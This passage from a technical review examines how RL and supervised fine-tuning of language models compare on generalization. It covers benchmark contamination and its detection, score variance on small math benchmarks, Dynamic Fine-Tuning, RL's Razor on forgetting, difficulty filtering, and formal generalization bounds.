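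Adding test questions only to the RL data made less difference. It lowered the final Qwen score from 40.5 to 39.7 and raised the Llama score from 35.4 to 37.6. These RL runs were short, so longer training on the same questions could have a larger effect.

### Detecting leaks after RL

Many leak detectors look for text to which a model assigns unusually high probability. This makes sense for pre-training and SFT, which raise the probability of the training text, but RL has no reference response to make more likely.

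*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detector called Self-Critique. It asks the model to solve a problem, shows the model its solution, and asks for a different one. It then compares the entropy of the next-token predictions throughout the two responses. If RL has trained the model to follow one path on that problem, the second response should resemble the first.

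To test this, the researchers put half of the AIME24 and AIME25 questions into a much larger RL training set and kept the other half out. They ran a similar test with two sets of generated logic puzzles. They measured each detector's AUC, the probability that it gives a random leaked question a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Self-Critique averaged 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. For the Qwen model, three detectors based directly on token probabilities averaged between 0.44 and 0.51.

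Self-Critique is useful progress, but an AUC of 0.70 is too low to establish that any particular question leaked. Each AIME test has only about 15 leaked and 15 clean questions, so an AUC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.09. RL can also make a model's solutions to new problems more alike, so similarity alone does not prove a leak. Self-Critique worked better on GSM8K questions with fewer signs of having leaked in pre-training.

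Wang and colleagues found that contamination detectors become less reliable when supervised fine-tuning on contaminated data is followed by RL on clean data. A final model that the detectors don't flag may therefore still have trained on the benchmark. Inspecting the training data is much more reliable, but outside researchers rarely have access to it.

### How much a score can change by chance

AIME has 30 questions a year, so one question is worth 3.3 points. If a model has a 50 percent chance of success and makes one attempt at each question, the standard error is

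$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{30}}\approx0.091,$$

or about 9 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 13 points if their errors are independent. One model would then need to lead by about 25 points for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

More attempts per question reduce the noise in a score only up to a point. Suppose a model solves half of a test's 30 questions with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. With ten attempts per question, the standard error of its average score on these questions is 2.3 points. But a claim about generalization also covers similar questions, and another 30 might be easier or harder. Including that uncertainty raises the standard error to 5.9 points, and reducing it below 5.5 would require more questions, however many attempts the model gets at each.

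In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 20 random seeds each. A seed sets the random choices made while a model writes its answers. Scores varied across seeds by up to 15 points on AIME24 and 13 points on AMC23, which has 40 questions. Running the same model on different computing clusters changed its AIME24 score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds. The team recommends using at least ten seeds for benchmarks this small.

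Averages over several attempts can still be unstable. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B made eight attempts at each question in the HMMT25 competition. Three evaluation seeds gave averages of 21.7, 20.4 and 27.1 percent, and pass@8 ranged from 33.3 to 50.0 percent. The average over four competitions was much steadier, between 34.0 and 35.3 percent.

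Training adds another source of variation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of reasoning in Greek, three training runs that differed only in seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That spread was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training method in the study. The weakest run gave no answer in the required form 41 percent of the time, compared with 10 and 3 percent for the others. Testing a single trained model with more seeds would not reveal this variation.

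### Gains that disappear on the next year's exam

Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested published models under the same conditions, with ten seeds for each AIME exam. Their results include these changes from the starting model, in percentage points:

| Trained model | Method | Starting model | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | RL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | RL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.3 | +0.1 |
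| Open Reasoner Zero | RL | Qwen2.5-7B | +16.4 | +15.7 |
| DeepScaleR | RL | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| OpenThinker | SFT | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +18.2 | +18.7 |
| s1.1 | SFT | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +6.7 | +13.7 |

The researchers conclude that RL methods are prone to overfitting and that SFT generalizes better. The first two rows fit this conclusion, but Open Reasoner Zero and DeepScaleR kept nearly all of their gains. LIMR and Oat-Zero-7B started from the model that could complete a fifth of the AIME24 questions and none of the AIME25 questions. RL may have brought out leaked AIME24 answers, which the model did not have for AIME25. The table is not enough to distinguish this from overfitting or chance, since a 10-point gain is only three questions.

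The evaluation also doesn't compare RL and SFT under controlled conditions. OpenThinker and s1.1 trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. They could also use 32,768 tokens per response, while the models based on Qwen2.5-Math could use only 4,096. The results show that SFT on good solutions can improve performance on a new exam, but they don't show that SFT would generalize better than RL with the same data and response length.

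A lower score on a newer exam alone does not show that older questions leaked. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) reports that, across AIME exams from 1983 to 2025, most models did much worse on the 1994 and 2025 exams than on others. The 1994 questions had been public for decades, so both exams may just be harder for these models. Comparing gains over the same starting model partly controls for difficulty, and testing a second model family helps show whether the pattern is specific to one model's training data.

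### Designing a sound comparison

Researchers should split training and test data according to the claim they want to test. To test whether a model can handle new types of problem, they should keep whole problem templates out of training. For claims about new users, they should split by user, as the InstructGPT paper did with OpenAI's customers. They also need a separate validation set for choosing checkpoints and settings. At least one test should use questions written or generated after the base model's release.

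Researchers should replace numbers with placeholders, search both the SFT examples and the RL prompts for copies of test questions, and report how many they removed. They should also run the partial-question test on the base model. If some questions appear to have leaked, reporting the comparison with and without them would show whether the ranking depends on them. Both methods should start from the same model and train on the same cleaned prompts.

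A useful report gives the starting model's score, the number of questions and attempts, and the share of answers the scorer could not parse. Hochlehnert and colleagues also recommend publishing the prompts, code and model outputs. The outputs let other researchers compare two policies question by question, which is more precise than comparing their average scores. If two policies have similar overall accuracy but one is right and the other wrong on 20 percent of questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2 percentage points with 500 questions and 8 with 30.

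Both methods also need several training runs. In the Greek study, the standard deviation between runs was 4.4 points. With three runs of each method, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of 3.6 points, so a 5-point lead would be inconclusive. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about ten runs of each method. That is expensive for a large model, but researchers could use a smaller one and then check the result with a few runs of a larger model.

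## Theoretical explanations and guarantees

Even a well-designed comparison can show only whether RL did better than SFT on some unfamiliar prompts, not why. Researchers have attributed the difference to the weight SFT gives to unlikely answers, how far it moves the model, or the difficulty of its examples. Others have proved lower bounds on how well a trained policy will do on new prompts, though mostly for prompts like those in training.

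### The reward implied by supervised fine-tuning

For a prompt $x$ with the example answer $y^*$, SFT changes the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$. This can be rewritten as an average over the policy's own responses:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\mathbf 1[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

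The indicator $\mathbf 1[y=y^*]$ is 1 for the example answer and 0 for any other, so only one term of the sum is nonzero, and in that term the two probabilities cancel. Reinforcement learning follows the same kind of average, with the reward $r(x,y)$ in place of the fraction. The fraction is the implied reward that Jiang and colleagues describe, which is the indicator divided by the policy's probability of the answer. An example answer with probability 0.01 has a weight of 100, and one with probability 0.5 has a weight of 2.

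Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, argue that these large weights make training unstable and cause the model to overfit answers to which it assigns low probability. The identity is correct, but the size of the weights overstates the problem. A policy samples an answer with probability 0.01 once in 100 attempts on average, which exactly offsets its weight of 100. For a single token with probability $p$, the SFT gradient with respect to the token's own score (the number the model converts into a probability) has size $1-p$. This is 0.99 at $p=0.01$ and 0.5 at $p=0.5$, so SFT pushes the unlikely token about twice as hard, even though its weight is 50 times as large.

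Their correction, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss on each token by the model's current probability of that token:

$$L_{\mathrm{DFT}}=\mathbb E_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\Big[-\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\log p_t\Big],$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the $t$-th token of the example answer and $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats the weight as a fixed number. The push on a token now has size $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0099 at $p=0.01$ and 0.25 at $p=0.5$. DFT therefore does more than remove an imbalance. It pushes the likelier of these two tokens about 25 times as hard and nearly ignores the other.

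The team trained five models on 100,000 mathematics problems with solutions. These are their average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

DFT beat SFT every time, but some of the improvement over the untrained models may come from the test setup. On MATH500, DFT raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 40.1 to 68.2, but *Reasoning or Memorization?* measured 72.2 for the untrained model with different prompts and sampling. Minerva gives better evidence because it shows few signs of leaked questions. The untrained model scored about 14 on it in both studies, and DFT raised that to 30.2, compared with 16.7 for SFT.

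DFT also scored higher than RL in one experiment. The team sampled four solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model being trained, and kept the correct ones. Ordinary SFT on these solutions gave an average of 24.0, GRPO gave 32.0, and DFT gave 35.4. The experiment used a single small model and only four rollouts per prompt for GRPO, so it does not show that DFT can generally replace RL.

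The derivation only partly explains these results. It weights each example by the probability of the whole answer, which is tiny for long answers. If each of 200 tokens has probability 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about $7\times10^{-10}$. When Wu and colleagues tried this version on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average score was 15.8, slightly below the untrained model's. Only the token-by-token approximation worked. Even the exact version would not reward correct answers that differ from the example, and rewarding those answers is a large part of what a verifier adds.

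DFT is predictably weak at teaching a model facts it doesn't know. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2 to 36.6 percent, while DFT lowered it to 30.1. A model that doesn't know a fact gives the right answer a low probability, so DFT hardly trains on it. The mathematics benchmarks are fairly close to the training data, so better evidence of transfer comes from training on 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions, and testing on programming. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on HumanEval fell from 62.2 to 54.9 after SFT but rose to 67.7 after DFT.

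### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that among the many policies that solve a new task, RL finds one close to the starting policy, and that this closeness protects older abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. They trained with each method dozens of times under different settings, then compared the best trade-offs between new and old abilities. RL used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty.

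As RL improved performance on the new task, scores on unrelated benchmarks such as MMLU and HumanEval hardly changed. SFT reached similar scores on the new task but lost much more performance on other tasks, especially after training on mathematics. In the robot experiment, the old ability was opening and closing drawers.

The team then looked for a measurement that predicts forgetting. They built a small version of the problem in which a network learns to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and any digit with the correct parity counts as a right answer. The old task was recognizing pictures of clothing. The best predictor was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0,\pi)$, the divergence between the starting policy $\pi_0$ and the trained policy $\pi$, measured on prompts from the new task. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34 to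 58 percent for measures of how far the parameters had moved. For the language models, a quadratic function of the divergence explained 71 percent.

Two interventions strengthen the explanation. SFT on the set of correct labels closest to the starting policy caused even less forgetting than RL, and SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL. The team also compared four objectives on the chemistry task to see which part of RL mattered. GRPO and a simpler method that learns only from the policy's own correct rollouts behaved alike. SFT caused more forgetting, as did SimPO, an offline method that also learns from wrong answers. Fresh rollouts from the current policy therefore seem to matter more than negative examples.

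### Close, but not the closest

Shenfeld and colleagues also give a theorem in which policy gradient training converges to the policy with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0)$ among those that always succeed. It assumes a finite set of responses, a reward of 0 or 1, a convex family of policies and some further technical conditions. The idea is easy to see with three possible responses:

| Response | Starting policy | Closest policy that is always correct | Ordinary gradient ascent at 99% accuracy |
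|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 40% | 80% | 96% |
| B (correct) | 10% | 20% | 3% |
| C (wrong) | 50% | 0% | 1% |

Discarding the wrong response and rescaling the others gives the third column, whose divergence from the starting distribution is $\log 2\approx0.69$. SFT on examples that all use B would be just as accurate but would end at a divergence of $\log 10\approx2.30$.

In the argument for the theorem, training alternates between reweighting the policy's responses toward correct ones and fitting the policy to the result. Small gradient steps behave differently, as shown in the last column, which assumes exact gradients and a separate adjustable score for each response. A starts out more likely than B, so it gains faster, and the ratio between them rises from 4 to about 30. If training continued forever, all the probability would go to A, at a divergence of 0.92 from the starting policy.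 RL still ends up much closer to the start than SFT on B would, but it doesn't reach the closest correct policy, and it loses diversity. Barzdukas and colleagues proved the same effect for mixtures of policies.

The theorem uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0)$, although $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0,\pi)$ best predicted forgetting. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0,\pi)$ is infinite for any policy that never gives a wrong answer the starting policy sometimes gave, so it cannot determine which of the policies that always succeed is closest to the starting policy. In the digit experiment, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0)$ predicted forgetting nearly as well, explaining 93 percent of the variation, so the mismatch matters more for the theory than for the measurements.

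Other evidence supports a general tendency for models that change less in training to forget less, but not a simple law. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO moved the policy less than SFT and lost less on other tasks. However, the correlation between KL and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets was only 0.52. In comparisons between ordinary SFT and SFT on the model's own responses, a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Huan and colleagues likewise found that RL moved the model least, but their drift measurements do not show that larger moves always cause larger losses.

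*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) studies a simple mathematical model with one old and one new behavior. SFT on new data alone drives the share of the old behavior to zero. The paper's version of RL preserves the old behavior, but the RL target explicitly includes that behavior, while the SFT data do not. Mixing old examples into the SFT data prevents the collapse. In practice, RL can also lose the old behavior if that behavior becomes so rare that no sampled batch contains it.

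All of this concerns forgetting, which is only part of generalization. A model that never changes has zero divergence and forgets nothing, but it also learns nothing that could transfer. RL's Razor helps explain why RL lost less than SFT in the text version of the card game. It does not explain how RL raised how many navigation steps a model got right in unfamiliar cities, since staying close to the starting model cannot produce a new skill. Lin and colleagues' KL penalty for SFT, which preserved instruction following unreliably, shows the same limit.

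### How RL selects its examples

GRPO learns nothing from the rewards on a prompt if the rollouts are all right or all wrong. With eight rollouts per group, more than 99 percent of groups have mixed results on a prompt that the policy solves half the time, but only 34 percent do on a prompt that it solves 5 percent of the time. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this implicit selection of medium-difficulty examples accounts for RL's advantage over SFT.

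They tested the idea on Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that accept images. After brief initial training, the model answered each training question eight times. The team called a question easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. They then ran SFT on equal amounts of each kind. ImageNet-R contains drawings and other artistic versions of objects, and ImageNet-A contains unusually difficult photographs. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy was:

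| SFT examples | ImageNet (ID) | ImageNet-R (OOD) | ImageNet-A (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 |
| Easy | 79.2 | 59.4 | 42.2 |
| Medium | 85.5 | 58.7 | 42.5 |
| Hard | 85.3 | 43.3 | 34.9 |

Training on hard examples improved performance on familiar images as much as training on medium-difficulty examples did, but it seriously hurt performance on unfamiliar images. The effect was much smaller when the task was to locate an object from a description, where training the same model on hard examples changed its two out-of-distribution scores by +0.4 and −1.0 points.

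In a second experiment, the team compared SFT on all the data, GRPO on all the data, and SFT on filtered data. These are averages over two OOD tests for each task:

| Training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on everything | 56.5 | 57.6 |
| GRPO | 58.3 | 59.5 |
| SFT on medium examples | 59.0 | 60.4 |
| SFT on easy and medium examples | 59.4 | 61.1 |

(The paper prints 62.1 for the last figure, but its four scores average 61.1.) Filtering was also 3 to 5 times faster than GRPO, including the time to sort the examples. Filtered SFT led GRPO by only 0.7 to 1.6 points, so the safest conclusion is that the two did about equally well.

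The benefit seems to come from dropping the hard examples, since adding easy ones, which GRPO effectively ignores, did not hurt. This differs slightly from the explanation Lu and colleagues began with. The hard examples made up only 13.5 percent of the image-classification data for the larger model but produced much larger gradients than the rest. Even a 5 percent share lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.7 points compared with none. Some may have been hard only because the required label was odd. Scoring required an exact match, so a model that used a different word for the right object would have failed all eight attempts.

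Hou and colleagues found that an SFT set limited to questions RL had solved beat a larger set on general reasoning, which is indirect evidence from text that excluding hard problems can help. But excluding them does not always help. Yuan and colleagues raised pass@256 by training only on problems the model had failed in every rollout, and DELTA's HAS problems were all hard at the start. A fixed filter also differs from RL's selection, which changes as the policy improves and can eventually include problems that were once too hard.

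All three explanations concern answers that are unlikely under the starting model. DFT gives their tokens little weight, RL rarely samples them, and the filter removes questions for which the model never produced a correct answer. Training on such answers is probably one reason ordinary SFT can do damage, but it cannot be the only one. Ren and colleagues' models learned from another model's long solutions and still improved in many areas, and Lin and colleagues repaired SFT on Sokoban just by varying the names of the moves. Hou and colleagues' theorem suggests that coverage of rare solution methods also matters. Unlikely examples may therefore be harmful when they are noisy or narrow, but useful when they teach a method that works on other problems.

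### A guarantee for verifiable rewards

Formal generalization bounds limit how far a policy's true average reward can fall below its average reward on the training prompts, rather than comparing RL with SFT. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) give such a bound for RLVR in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. "Non-vacuous" means that the guaranteed accuracy is high enough to be informative, unlike a guarantee that accuracy is at least zero.

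Their method is a PAC-Bayes bound, which penalizes a model for the amount of information it takes to describe. A description of $C$ bits can pick out at most $2^C$ different models. The fewer models training can choose from, the less likely it is that one of them did well on the training prompts by luck. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true average reward $R$ satisfies

$$R\geq\hat R-\Delta\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\log2+2\log C+\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

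Here $\hat R$ is the measured average over $m$ training prompts with $n$ responses each, $C$ is the compressed size of the change to the model, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. The 1 in the first parentheses comes from sampling prompts, and $1/\sqrt n$ comes from sampling responses. To separate the two, the team rewrote each response as a fixed function of the prompt, the model and some random numbers drawn independently of both. Developers can easily sample more responses, so the main constraint is the number of training prompts.

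A normally fine-tuned model takes far too many bits to describe, so in each of four domains the team trained a teacher from Qwen3.5-4B with RLVR, then trained a student to imitate the teacher's predictions on the student's own rollouts. Training could adjust only 3,984 numbers in the student, and the team afterward rounded each one to one of five values. For mathematics, the whole change to the model fits into 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte. The students kept 84 to 97 percent of their teachers' accuracy.

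At 95 percent confidence, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy. In the formula, with 456,285 mathematics prompts and 64 responses per prompt, sampling prompts lowers the guarantee by 7.7 points, sampling responses lowers it by 1.0, and measuring accuracy on only 4,096 of the prompts lowers it by another 2.2. With the 17,391 questions that Hou and colleagues used, the same student would have a penalty of about 44 points.

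This is an impressive technical result, but the guarantee covers only the tiny student, not the teacher, whose penalty would be far above 100 points. It also assumes that the training prompts are drawn independently from the same distribution as future prompts. The database-query data contain about 2.5 million synthetic questions on 16,583 databases, or around 150 per database. The small penalty there makes sense for new questions about a similar mix of databases. If the guarantee had to cover new databases, the number of independent draws would be closer to 16,583 and the penalty would exceed 40 points.

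The bound also doesn't depend on how the model was trained. An SFT model with the same compressed size and measured accuracy would get the same guarantee, so the bound can't explain why RL might generalize better. A developer who only wants a guarantee can get one more simply from a test set. With one response to each of 4,096 held-out prompts, a standard inequality gives a 95 percent lower confidence limit 1.9 percentage points below the measured accuracy.

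### A guarantee for human preferences

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) use algorithmic stability in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. An algorithm is stable if replacing one training prompt hardly changes how well the resulting policy does on any prompt. A stable algorithm cannot depend heavily on the peculiarities of its training set, so the policy's performance on the training prompts is a good guide to its performance on new prompts from the same distribution.

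They show that the trained policy's shortfall from the best possible policy is of order $n^{-1/2}$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $n$ is now the number of training prompts. Going from 10,000 prompts to 40,000 would roughly halve the limit. The shortfall concerns the usual objective, reward minus a KL penalty. The proof relies on these main assumptions:

- Every response $a$ to a prompt $x$ has a fixed list of numerical features $\phi(x,a)$ of limited size, and the true reward is linear in them, so that $r(x,a)=\langle\theta^*,\phi(x,a)\rangle$.
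- Training has access to this true reward, and the policy has the exact mathematical form of the optimal one.
- The features that vary among responses to the training prompts almost span the features of every possible prompt and response. The part they miss shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$.

The bound accounts for having too few prompts, but it assumes the true reward is known. It therefore leaves out one of the main difficulties of RLHF, which is that a policy can exploit errors in a learned reward model.

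The result extends to training with stochastic gradient ascent, but the bound then includes another term of order $T^{-1/8}$ after $T$ steps, which shrinks slowly. Making this term as small as the first takes about $n^4$ steps, or $10^{16}$ for 10,000 prompts. Actual training may well converge faster than this worst case. Li and colleagues checked the predicted rates in simulations with 24 and 32 features, not on language models. They give no numerical guarantee for a real model, and the constants in the bound could be large.

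### Why these bounds do not predict transfer

Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to prompts from a different distribution. For $m'$ target prompts with $n'$ responses each, and a model chosen without using those prompts, the true average reward $R_Q$ on the target distribution satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_Q\geq\hat R_Q-\Delta\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n'}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m'}}.$$

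With 4,096 target prompts and 64 responses each, the penalty is only 2.4 points at 95 percent confidence. But $\hat R_Q$ is the model's measured reward on the target prompts, so a developer must first collect those prompts and be able to check the answers. The formula does not account for the training prompts or how they differ from the target prompts, so it cannot predict the result of an OOD test. It can only give a conservative lower bound on reward after a developer has run the test.

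The team's cross-domain results illustrate this. They tested each student on the other three domains, and its guaranteed accuracy was higher than the base model's accuracy in nine of the twelve cases. The student trained on mathematics gained 25.9 points on general knowledge, while the one trained on database queries lost 4.0 points on mathematics. The same formula applies to both cases, and only the measurements differ. The large gain may not reflect better reasoning alone, since both the mathematics and general-knowledge scorers looked for a final answer inside a LaTeX box.

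The feature-coverage assumption in the RLHF analysis comes closer to a condition for transfer, since it describes what the training prompts must contain. But it is hard to check for a real language model because nobody knows a fixed list of features in which human preferences are linear. It also excludes many of the most important cases. For example, if every training prompt uses the same rule for face cards, the data may lack the variation needed to show how the right answer depends on that rule.

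The KL divergence in *RL's Razor* is the most practical early warning of forgetting among the quantities in these papers, because a developer can measure it during training without prompts from other tasks. It predicts how much a model will forget, but the prediction has no formal guarantee and its empirical support is mixed. A developer would still need an OOD test to find out whether a new skill transfers.
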